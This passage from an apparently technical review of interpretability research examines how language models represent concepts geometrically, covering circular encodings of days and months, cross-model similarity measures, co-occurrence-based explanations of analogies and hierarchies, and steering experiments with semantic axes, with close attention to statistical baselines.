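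The predicted division ranked no higher than fourth of the ten in any layer. The test therefore shows no sign of the two groups in this model, but it can't rule out a weak tendency. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the six directions span five dimensions, but this result was almost guaranteed. Six centred vectors span at most five dimensions, and random ones nearly always span all five.

Another test in the same study had enough items. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of moral dilemma, one for each pair of foundations. For example, a nurse who breaks a rule to relieve a patient's pain sets care against authority. The 15 probe directions have 105 pairwise cosines, which were higher on average when the two kinds of dilemma shared a foundation. In the layer where this gap was largest, the average was .273 for pairs that shared a foundation and .196 for pairs that didn't. Shuffling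 the labels of the 15 directions gave a p-value of .0001. The gap was positive in every layer, so choosing the best layer doesn't explain it. Shared vocabulary might explain it, since dilemmas about authority tend to mention rules and superiors whatever the other foundation is.

The study also provides good evidence that the six foundations share a component. Their mean cosine was .26, compared with .013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, whose probes used the same number of matched sentences. Matching each concept with its own neutral sentences mattered, because when the non-moral concepts shared one neutral set, their mean cosine rose to .53, close to the .5 expected for unrelated concepts that share a neutral set. The shared component may still reflect emotion rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and the comparison set did not isolate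 emotion.

Reblitz-Richardson measured how stable the directions were by resampling each set of sentence pairs 200 times with replacement. From layer 6 onwards, the new directions had a mean cosine above .8 with the original in nearly every case. But each resample contains about 64% of the original pairs, so this is weak evidence that a direction would stay similar with new sentences. Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from an independent set of moral vignettes, with just five per foundation. Their cosines with the directions from the original sentences were only .07 to .21, though still well above the .016 typical of unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. Comparing directions for different foundations across the two sets would show whether the agreement is specific to each foundation or comes only from a component they share.

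Clustering almost entirely failed to recover the moral foundations. When K-means and another method grouped the 7B model's hidden states for moral sentences, the groups' adjusted mutual information with the foundation labels never exceeded .032. Yet linear probes identified the foundations almost perfectly. Clustering tends to follow the largest differences among hidden states, and the foundations evidently account for little of that variation, so a failure to find clusters is not evidence that a model lacks a distinction.

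### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues distinguish two-dimensional features from pairs of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and two dog breeds might never be active together. A ring can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values.

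Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. For the days of the week in GPT-2, it was 0.95 bits. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around some line. They grouped GPT-2's sparse-autoencoder features into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by a combination of the two scores. Days came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. Months fell to 105th when they combined the scores differently.

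The scores therefore help to find candidates, but they don't single out the circles. They also ignore order, so a ring with the days in a random order would score just as well. Apollo Research likewise finds it interesting that the days are in order, not that they lie close together. Seven items have 7! = 5,040 orderings. A circle looks the same from any of seven starting points and in either direction, so each arrangement accounts for 14 orderings, leaving 360 distinct circles. A random arrangement therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of being correct. For 12 months the chance is about 1 in 20 million, so the circle of months is much stronger evidence of order.

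Choosing among plots raises these chances somewhat. The circles were clearest on the second and third principal components for days and months, and on the third and fourth for years. If a researcher can choose among four planes, the chance of finding the days in order rises to at most 1 in 90. The first component reflects intensity, which sets the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues think the whole shape may be closer to a cone.

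Engels and colleagues describe the arrangement of the years 1900 to 1999 as circular, although 1999 doesn't lead back to 1900. But smooth variation along a line also produces curves in principal components. Showing that the curve closes would require comparing the distance between the first and last years with the distance between neighbouring years.

A fitted circle is weaker evidence than one that appears in the leading principal components. For experiments on calendar arithmetic, Engels and colleagues trained a linear map from five principal components to a circle. The averages for seven days span at most six dimensions, so five components would explain about five sixths of the variation in a randomly chosen circular order. The researchers had already seen circles in the top two components of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so their argument doesn't depend on the fit. GPT-2 also has a circle,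 but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

Apollo Research suspects that circles are just the easiest examples of a common phenomenon, because they can be plotted in two dimensions and earlier work on modular arithmetic had taught researchers to look for them. That may be right, but Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes and don't know whether few exist or their method missed them.

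### Scrambling the week

If a model represents the days of the week in a fixed circle, that circle should stay the same when a prompt changes the order of the week. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a redefined calendar whose only valid order began, for example, with Wednesday and then Monday, and repeated after the seventh day. They then asked which day came a certain number of steps after a given day. They averaged the hidden state at the end of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, over 36 questions about each day.

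They compared the averages with the imposed order by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares tables of distances instead of vectors. One table holds the dissimilarity, 1 minus the cosine, between the mean-centred vectors for each pair of days. The other holds the distances that the hypothesis predicts, which for a circle of N items are

T(i, j) = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|).

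On the normal calendar, Monday is one step from Tuesday and Sunday, and three from Thursday and Friday. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables across the 21 pairs of days. Because it uses ranks, it measures whether closer days have more similar vectors, but not whether the vectors form an exact circle.

The table gives average scores over ten random orders.

| Model | Days, imposed order | Days, normal order |
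|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | .87 | −.03 |
| Gemma-E2B (the smallest Gemma) | .60 | −.06 |
| Qwen-27B | .67 | −.01 |
| Qwen-9B | .10 | .44 |
| Qwen-4B | .31 | .24 |

In the two largest models, the new order almost completely replaced the normal one, but in Qwen-9B most of the normal order remained. A claim about how a model arranges the days therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the model.

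A high score could be misleading if the vectors would score well against any order. David and Fomin therefore scored Gemma-31B's vectors against all 5,040 orderings of the days, and the imposed ordering tied for first. They report that 15 orderings tied, but the number should be a multiple of 14 because each circle can be read as 14 orderings, with seven possible starting days and two directions.

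Their other control deals with anisotropy. The raw vectors lay in such a narrow cone that the average cosine between neighbouring days was .986 in the imposed order and .979 in the normal week. To test whether the cone could produce a high score, they shuffled the names of the days among the real vectors 2,000 times. Shuffling breaks only the link between vectors and days, leaving the vectors and the angles between them unchanged.

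With seven days, this test cannot produce a p-value below about .003. Of the 5,040 possible orderings of the day labels, 14 give the imposed circle, counting rotations and reversals, and so get exactly the same score as the real labels. The minimum is therefore 14/5,040 = .0028, and more shuffles would only estimate it more precisely. Someone who looked for a circle of days in 20 layers and multiplied the p-value by 20 to correct for the search could get no lower than .056.

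David and Fomin's design avoids this limit by imposing ten different orders. Gemma-31B's p-value was .005 or less for each order, and ten such results are far less likely by chance than one. With 12 items, such as months, no shuffle matched the real score.

The questions may have helped to produce the 12-item circles. Each asked which item came one to six steps ahead, and the hidden state at the end of a prompt partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. The correct answers for January would be the next six months in the imposed order, and five of those would also be correct for the month that follows January in that order. Averaging the hidden states over the questions would then make neighbouring months similar even if the model had no map of the year. This can't explain the result for days, because moving one to six steps from any day reaches all the others. The imposed order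 of the days also fitted better than the normal one when the prompt only mentioned a day, by .52 in Gemma-31B and .41 in Qwen-27B.

Position in the prompt is another possible confound, since days that are neighbours in the new order are also neighbours in the list. David and Fomin tested part of this by changing how the prompt described the end of the week. They measured closure, the distance between the last day and the first divided by the typical distance between neighbours, which is about 1 for a closed ring. The measure adapts a check for the "horseshoes" described by Diaconis, Goel and Holmes in 2008, arcs like those that principal components produce from a plain sequence. In Gemma-31B, closure was 2.09 for a plain list and 2.19 when the prompt mentioned the first and last days together without relating them. Closure fell to 1.47 when the prompt linked the two positions without naming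 the days together, and to 1.09 when the prompt said directly that the last day was followed by the first. In Qwen-27B, linking only the positions barely changed closure (1.85, against 1.96 for the list), so the evidence that stating the relation affects closure is weaker for that model.

When David and Fomin's prompts arranged the seven days in a family tree instead, the ring disappeared and the vectors in both large models separated by level in the tree, with scores of .67 and .68. Renaming the points of a stored ring couldn't have changed its shape this way. The models might still have rearranged stored vectors instead of building new ones, and David and Fomin don't determine which happened.

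### Similarity between models

Researchers can also use tables of distances to compare models whose vectors have different lengths and unrelated axes. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that representations converge as models become more capable, even between text and image models. If so, some of the geometry would reflect the world or the data rather than accidents of training one network.

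Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can look more alike simply because they have more dimensions and more layers, whatever they have learned. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities between inputs in one model with those in the other. If two models gave n inputs unrelated random vectors with d dimensions, the simplest version of CKA would be about d/(n + d). That is .16 at the lowest ratio of dimensions to inputs in their study (.19) and .89 at the highest (8). The number of layers matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so a high match by chance is more likely.

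Their correction shuffles which input in one model corresponds to which input in the other, using the same shuffle for every layer, and takes the best match among the layers each time. If c is the 95th percentile of these results (with the real one included), the calibrated score is

max((observed − c)/(1 − c), 0).

An observed score of .30 becomes .26 if c is .05, but only .07 if c is .25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from .86 to .45. They also measured the share of an input's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. For unrelated models of any size, this share would be about 10/1,023, or 1%. The correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near .85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are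 neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, the share of links that two models' trees have in common also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was .968.

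However, the tree depends heavily on local structure, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. A high correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore expected, and the result is only moderate evidence of agreement on a larger scale.

Their evidence about distances is clearer. They gave each shared link a weight of exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂|/τ), where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, so a smaller τ penalizes differences more. With τ = .1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to .39. About 39% of the calibrated neighbour overlap remained at that setting, and about 6% at τ = .01. Some decline was inevitable, since reducing τ can only lower the weights. But the rise in overlap with model capability also flattened, which lower weights don't guarantee. As models become more capable,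 they seem to converge on which things are alike, but much less on how alike they are. A cosine of .6 between two concepts in one model is therefore a poor guide to the cosine in another, even if the concepts are close in both.

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used the same calibration to compare how 23 language models respond to context. They recorded how the vectors of about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed from naming a concept to mentioning, for instance, the feelings it evokes. The main direction of movement explained only 7 to 15% of the variance, so words moved in many different ways. They also compared each model's pattern of movements with that of Qwen2.5-32B. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to have patterns more similar to Qwen2.5-32B's (r = .78). The correlation between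 similarity and model size was only .31 and was not significant.

As with shuffled word pairs, a high calibrated score doesn't rule out frequency as the cause, because both models might move frequent words less than rare ones. Shuffling only among words of similar frequency would keep the effect of frequency in the null, so any agreement above the null would need another explanation.

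## What word co-occurrence alone produces

Embeddings made only from counts of which words occur near each other contain many of the patterns described so far. In 2025 and 2026, overlapping groups of researchers derived parallelograms, circles and hierarchies from such counts. Their results predict the geometry of a system that has learned only pairwise word statistics, so they can serve as a null model for claims about language models.

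### From counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur in the same short window of text. If the two words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from independence for each pair of words:

M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

The entry is 0 for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts, positive for words that co-occur more often, and −2 for words that never do. It is close to pointwise mutual information (PMI), an older measure defined as log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). Nava and Wyart give the exact relation, M\* = 2 tanh(PMI/2). A pair that co-occurs 1.2 times as often as chance scores .18 on both measures. PMI is harder to fit because it is minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur.

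Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec in effect factorises a PMI matrix shifted by a constant. Karkada and colleagues build on a later result that word2vec training approximately finds the embedding table W that minimises ‖WWᵀ − M\*‖². The dot product of two words' embeddings then approximates their entry in M\* as closely as the number of dimensions allows.

The solution comes from the eigenvectors of M\*. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word in such a way that multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1 and ordered by the size of their eigenvalues λ, the embedding of word i is

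wᵢ = (√|λ₁| φ₁(i), √|λ₂| φ₂(i), …, √|λ_d| φ_d(i)).

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the construction with four equally common words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two words co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance if they agree on royalty and half as often as chance if they don't, and that this rate is multiplied by 1.2 if they agree on gender and by .8 if they don't. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty but not on gender, so they co-occur 1.5 × .8 = 1.2 times as often as chance, which gives .18 in M\*.

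| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | .57 | .18 | −.50 | −.86 |
| woman | .18 | .57 | −.86 | −.50 |
| king | −.50 | −.86 | .57 | .18 |
| queen | −.86 | −.50 | .18 | .57 |

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 2.11, is proportional to (−1, −1, 1, 1) and separates commoners from royalty. The next, with eigenvalue .75, is proportional to (−1, 1, −1, 1) and separates male from female. A two-dimensional embedding therefore puts man at (−.73, −.43), woman at (−.73, .43), king at (.73, −.43) and queen at (.73, .43), so king − man + woman equals queen exactly. The procedure received no information about royalty or gender except through their effect on the counts.

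### Parallelograms from attributes

Earlier theories tried to predict which words would form a parallelogram. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) showed that if embeddings reproduce the co-occurrence counts exactly, and some further conditions hold, a single offset fits a set of pairs only if PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) is the same for every pair. This quantity is the log of the probability of finding x near y times the probability of finding y near x. For the pairs king–queen and man–woman, it must also be the same for king and man as for queen and woman, and the four word vectors must lie in one plane. In real embeddings, pairs with a higher value tended to have shorter offsets, as the theory predicts, with a correlation above .5. But Fournier and Dunbar consider the plane condition unlikely to hold, because real offsets are so far from parallel.

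*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) bases its derivation on paraphrase. On this account, king − man + woman is close to queen if the words around "king" and "woman" together have the same distribution as the words around "man" and "queen" together. The paper also derives error terms for departures from this condition and for statistical dependence within each pair.

Fournier and Dunbar calculated those terms from 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs that the paraphrase theory requires appeared in the same five-word window, yet word2vec trained with that window scored about as well as expected on analogies. For pairs that did appear, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million candidate pairs by how well each paraphrased the original. The correct pair had an average rank of 727,000 in the best category and usually ranked in the millions. Paraphrase therefore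 can't explain why the arithmetic finds the right word.

Korchinski and colleagues assume that every word in the vocabulary has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female or plural, and that each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence probability independently of the others. Taking the log turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. The rank of the PMI matrix is then at most the number of attributes plus one, and every word's embedding is a constant vector plus one contribution from each attribute. The offset between two words that differ only in gender is therefore the same for every such pair.

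The parallelogram depends on taking the log of the co-occurrence ratios. If we embed the raw ratios from the four-word example in four dimensions, an extra pattern for the combination of royalty and gender distorts the parallelogram so much that king − man + woman lands nearer to king than to queen. Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference in embeddings made from Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. On the 2013 analogy questions, log ratios were more accurate than raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off in high dimensions. The scoring allowed the question words as answers, so the result doesn't depend on the rule that excludes them.

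Chiang and colleagues (2020) found that analogies survive when researchers delete every sentence that contains both words of a pair. Korchinski and colleagues explained that each word has only one partner of the opposite gender, so the deletion affects only one entry in its row of the matrix. The other entries still record that "king" tends to appear with male words and "queen" with female ones. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for such pairs to zero in the Wikipedia matrix, accuracy hardly fell.

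The assumption of independent attributes is an idealisation. It predicts perfectly parallel offsets, but real word2vec offsets are far from parallel. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", also don't fit a single list of attributes. Independent attributes may explain what real offsets have in common, but most of each offset comes from something else.

### Circles and lines from intervals

Karkada and colleagues describe each month or year by its position in time instead of by the yes-or-no attributes. They assume that two words' co-occurrence departs from chance by an amount that depends only on the distance between their positions, so January and March have the same entry in M\* as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, and Wikipedia counts fit it well for both months and years.

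The four seasons show how co-occurrence can produce a circle. Suppose each season's entry in the co-occurrence matrix is .9 with itself, .3 with its neighbours and −.1 with the opposite season. Two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), share the eigenvalue 1.0. They are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points, and using them as coordinates places spring, summer, autumn and winter in order around a circle. A faster wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only .2. The constant pattern has a larger eigenvalue, 1.4, but centring the vectors removes it.

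With more items, the embeddings also contain faster waves. If x is the position in the year, running from −1 to 1, the nth pair of components is aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx). When co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance, the amplitude aₙ is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly it decays. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so the top two components form a circle. The next wave bends the circle into a saddle. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve with ripples.

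The same result explains why linear probes can recover dates and places. A probe can approximate a straight line by adding a few low-frequency waves, so it can easily recover a year or a latitude even when no single component encodes it.

Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on word embeddings made from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. Both had the predicted circle of months and curve of years, but Gemma differed from the co-occurrence counts in two ways. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma when the prompt was just the month, but after "The month of the year is" the distortion faded over the layers. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar hidden states, which a theory based on time intervals wouldn't predict.

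Their most informative test removed all direct evidence about how months co-occur by setting every month–month entry of the matrix to the value for independent words, as if months appeared together only as often as chance predicts. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order around a circle (they left "May" out when computing the components), and the dot products between months closely matched the deleted entries.

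The order comes from the rest of the vocabulary. The deleted block had 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not. These results rule out the idea that the circle merely copies lists of months, and they suggest that the counts reflect the seasons themselves.

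### Hierarchies from taxonomic distance

Nava and Wyart apply the same approach to kinds of things. They assume that co-occurrence declines with distance in WordNet, so that "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism". In Wikipedia, the average entry of M\* fell roughly exponentially, as 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance). The derivation ignores how individual pairs vary around this average.

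It predicts that the leading components separate broad branches before narrow ones. In one example hierarchy, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, the pattern that separates the plant branch from the animal branch has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while the one that separates "flower" from "tree" has an eigenvalue of 1.8. The broad division has the larger eigenvalue because every word in both branches contributes to it.

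To test this, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted leading components with those of word2vec-style embeddings made from real counts and those of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. In both cases the agreement was clearly better than after shuffling words across the vocabulary, and also better than after shuffling them within each tree. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the agreement was much weaker, though still above the baselines. The theory therefore works best for the vectors that are most like word embeddings.

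They also repeated the parent-and-child test from the dispute over orthogonal hierarchies. They built artificial embeddings from the fitted curve, without a language model, and estimated each concept from a separate 70% of its words. The parent's vector was again nearly perpendicular to the difference between child and parent, but not when they replaced the parent with a random concept. Words held out of the estimates also lined up with the correct concept's direction, as they had in Gemma.

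The right angle therefore doesn't require any mechanism specific to hierarchies. But the distances in the artificial embeddings came from WordNet, so the hierarchy was already in the input. The result shows that smoothly declining co-occurrence is enough to produce the right angle. Testing embeddings made from the raw counts would show whether real text, with its irregularities, is enough too.

### Language models beyond word counts

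These proofs apply to word embeddings, but a language model also transforms its vectors layer by layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average effect of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which could help explain why co-occurrence shapes the geometry of real models.

Other results suggest that contexts can have similar vectors even when their next words differ. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small models on artificial languages in which every context had exactly one possible next word. In one language, a serial number followed by "dark red" and "small circle" always led to "red circle". Existing theory predicts that such training will make contexts with different answers equally far apart, whatever they mean. Early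 in training, however, contexts that shared a colour or shape were closer together. Given enough capacity and time, this structure faded and the predicted arrangement replaced it.

Contexts can have similar vectors without sharing a next word. This is less of a problem for theories based on pairs of words, since "dark red" and "light red" still occurred with the same set of answers. The fading matters more for interpretability, because the geometry of concepts can then depend on when training stopped.

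### Two readings

On a sceptical reading, word counts can produce parallelograms and hierarchies as well as the ring of months, so finding one of these shapes is little evidence of a special mechanism. Nava and Wyart similarly think the geometry of word embeddings in general may be useful to a model but did not arise because it is useful.

On a more generous reading, embeddings made from these counts encode something true about the world, learned indirectly from text. Texts about skiing mention December because that is when people ski, so the counts reflect the seasons. The test without month–month counts supports this reading, since the circle reappeared from the months' co-occurrence with words for weather and activities.

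The counts encode only shallow information, though. Under translation symmetry, they would be the same if the year ran backwards, so they can establish that January is next to December but not that January comes after December. They also reflect what people choose to write about. For example, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

A model trained only on text learns everything from the statistics of text, including whatever concepts it has, so the sceptical reading also goes too far if it dismisses anything that comes from statistics. It is more useful to distinguish what pairwise counts can supply from what depends on word order, context or computation.

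The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they bear on different claims. Neither affects the pattern claim, since the vectors form a ring whatever caused it. The generous reading supports the information claim, and the sceptical reading doesn't refute it. Neither reading shows whether the use claim is true, because the origin of a pattern doesn't determine what later layers do with it.

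The sceptical reading weakens the organisation claim most. The generous reading helps to show that the vectors are related to each other as the months are, but it doesn't help to show that the model relies on those relations.

### Measuring the excess over a simple embedding

Researchers can control for word co-occurrence by running the same analysis on a simple embedding model and reporting how much the language model adds. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) does this for published claims about place, time, pain and emotion. It replaces the language models' hidden states with averages of fixed word vectors from GloVe, word2vec and fastText, which discard word order and context.

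For place and time, he used data that Gurnee and Tegmark had released in 2024 in support of the view that language models learn more than superficial statistics. Fixed vectors explained 50 to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of 39,585 places and 42 to 57% of the variation in when 37,539 historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 had explained 88 to 91% of the variation. The gap is substantial, at least 29 percentage points, but the names alone provided more than half of what a reader might have credited to an internal map.

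Barenholtz found that most of the excess came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the items poorly, although a map or timeline should order them well. Some of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. Vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people and places with the same name, matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death for the items that had such vectors.

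The other two claims concerned inner states. Fixed vectors scored pain sentences, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", higher than controls about fear, sadness and other topics 85 to 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For twelve emotions in stories written under the same instructions as the Claude study, the corresponding figures were 84 to 88%. The writer was told never to name the emotion, but stories about grief share other words too, so leaving out the emotion's name does not rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

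A fair comparison between GloVe and a language model needs the same items, training and test split, centring, probe and number of dimensions. Dimensions matter because a probe can fit more with 4,096 numbers than with 300. Ideally, both models would also have been trained on the same text. The GloVe vectors came from 6 billion words, far fewer than a large language model is trained on, so some of the language model's advantage may come from the amount of text rather than from its layers. The language model's own token embeddings are a convenient second baseline, but they were trained together with its layers, so they don't reflect word counts alone.

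A paper should then report both scores, the difference between them with its margin of error, and the items that produce the difference. If the difference is close to zero, the analysis supports a claim about the statistics of text but no further claim about the model. A large difference shows that the model has something the simple embedding lacks, though this could still be a richer record of word associations.

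Models go beyond word co-occurrence most clearly when prompts change the geometry while using the same words. When David and Fomin scrambled the order of the days of the week, the largest models arranged the days in the new order. Averages of fixed word vectors couldn't have done this, because they would be identical for every order. Karkada and colleagues suspect that in a similar task, where prompts trace random walks on a grid, models compute something like co-occurrence statistics from the prompt itself. Even then, the models would be computing them as they read, which a fixed embedding cannot do.

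## Steering and other tests of whether the model uses the geometry

Geometry beyond what word counts produce may still play no part in a model's answers. The usual way to test the use claim is steering, which replaces a hidden state h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Steering can also bear on the organisation claim if the angle between two directions predicts how much steering along one changes behaviour related to the other.

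### What to compare a steering effect with

Adding a large enough vector in any direction changes a model's output, so adding v should have a larger effect than adding random vectors of the same length. This test is fairly easy to pass, because hidden states vary little along a random direction and later layers may be insensitive to it.

Shuffled labels give a harder comparison. As with the male-to-female direction, researchers can take an axis made from antonym pairs, swap the two words in randomly chosen pairs, and rescale the result to the original length. With ten pairs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the labels, or 512 if a direction and its reverse count as one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/512, or about .002.

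Steering can appear to work when it has only damaged the model. Suppose a model has to call a stone "soft" or "hard" and gives "soft" a probability of .1. A push that destroys the information about the word might move that probability to .5, which would look like successful steering towards "soft". Steering in the opposite direction can reveal this, because damage would raise the probability of "soft" again. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of "soft" after steering towards and away from it, then half their difference, (p₊ − p₋)/2, cancels the effect of any damage that is the same in both directions.

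Researchers should also test the steered model on unrelated tasks. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Stickland and colleagues in which steering modestly reduced performance on such tasks. The intended effect should also appear on tasks that weren't used to find the direction. For example, if the honest answer to most of the questions used to find an honesty direction is "yes", the direction may partly represent saying yes, and testing on more questions of the same kind won't reveal this.

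### Thirty-two axes and their spillover

In the 1950s Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and fast–slow. Three dimensions captured most of the differences in these ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked for the same structure in language models.

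Their human data came from a recent survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, such as "army" and "city", with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. They dropped four scales that nearly duplicated others, leaving 32. For each word, they gave the model four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the hidden states. The axis for each scale was the average difference between the vectors of ten antonym pairs, such as good–bad and great–terrible. The main experiments used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B.

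The words' positions along an axis correlated with people's ratings on the matching scale, with correlations from above .3 to above .8 that were slightly higher in the smaller model. The cosines between the axes closely followed the correlations between the scales in the survey, so if people tended to rate the same words as beautiful and soft, the two axes tended to point in similar directions. Three principal components explained over 45% of the axes' variance in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model, compared with about 9% expected for 32 unrelated axes.

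Kozlowski and Boutyline then tested whether these angles affect the model's answers. For example, they asked whether the model associates "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They added another axis, such as beautiful–ugly, to the hidden states, scaled to a third of the hidden states' length. They did this only at the tokens for "piano", so it could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the word. They steered in both directions and combined the results, which cancels the kind of damage described above.

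The spillover from one axis to another scale was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes. Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but each axis's effect on its own scale was also about ten times smaller. The larger model therefore seems harder to steer in general, so its weak spillover isn't evidence that its axes are more independent. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results.

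This result comes closer to supporting the organisation claim than most steering results do, because the angles between the axes predicted the spillover. If every axis has length 1, adding axis i to the hidden state h with strength α‖h‖ moves it along axis j by α‖h‖ cos(i, j). If the model's answer on scale j depends on the position along axis j, the answer should shift in proportion to the cosine. The result therefore suggests that the model's answers depend on the axes, or on something the axes have in common.

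### Would one shared component explain the spillover?

As with frequency, a shared component can make otherwise unrelated axes look related. If axes i and j have components aᵢ and aⱼ along a shared direction c, their cosine is aᵢaⱼ. For example, if the component is .8 for beautiful–ugly and .6 for soft–hard, the cosine is .48. Suppose the model's answers depend only on c, and the answer on each scale j depends on it in proportion to aⱼ. Steering along axis i moves the hidden state by aᵢ along c, so it changes the answer on scale j in proportion to aᵢaⱼ, which is the cosine. Spillover would then be exactly proportional to the cosine, even though the model had no specific link between beauty and softness.

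A single shared component could also produce the concentration of variance. If every pair of axes had the same cosine r, three components would explain (3 + 29r)/32 of the variance, which is 33% for a cosine of .26 and 45% for .39. A shared component could similarly explain the correlations with human ratings. If an axis measured only goodness and correlated at .8 with people's good–bad ratings, and those ratings correlated at .7 with beauty ratings, the axis would correlate at .56 with beauty ratings without containing anything specific to beauty.

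Good versus bad is the obvious candidate for c. The first principal component corresponds closely to it in both the survey and the models. The second and third components match less well individually, but the two three-dimensional subspaces are closely aligned, which a single shared component wouldn't produce. This is good evidence that the axes share more than one dimension with human ratings. But the steering effects could still come mainly from good versus bad, so the alignment doesn't show that the spillover depends on more than one dimension.

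Word frequency could also explain the spillover, because markedness and the preference for positive words make one pole of many scales more common. Steering towards that pole might then make the model favour whichever answer word is more common. If frequency is the cause, the spillover is little evidence about the model's concepts. If the cause is a good-versus-bad dimension, the model is using a dimension that also dominates human ratings, but this supports a claim about one concept rather than about the relations among 32.

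To distinguish these explanations, researchers can estimate the good–bad direction from a separate set of words, project it out of all the axes, and steer with what remains. In the example above, the remaining cosine would be 0. If the original cosine had been .60 instead of .48, the remaining cosine would be (.60 − .48)/(.6 × .8) = .25. Spillover that still followed these remaining cosines would be evidence of more specific links. Random directions and swapping words within antonym pairs are less useful baselines here. Random directions are nearly at right angles to every axis, so all the explanations predict little spillover from them, and swapping words weakens the shared component along with everything else.

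For frequency, researchers could steer with a direction computed from common and rare neutral words and check whether it also pushes answers towards the positive poles. Kozlowski and Boutyline report neither baseline, so their results support a connection between angles and answers but don't show how many concepts are involved.

### Predicting errors from angles

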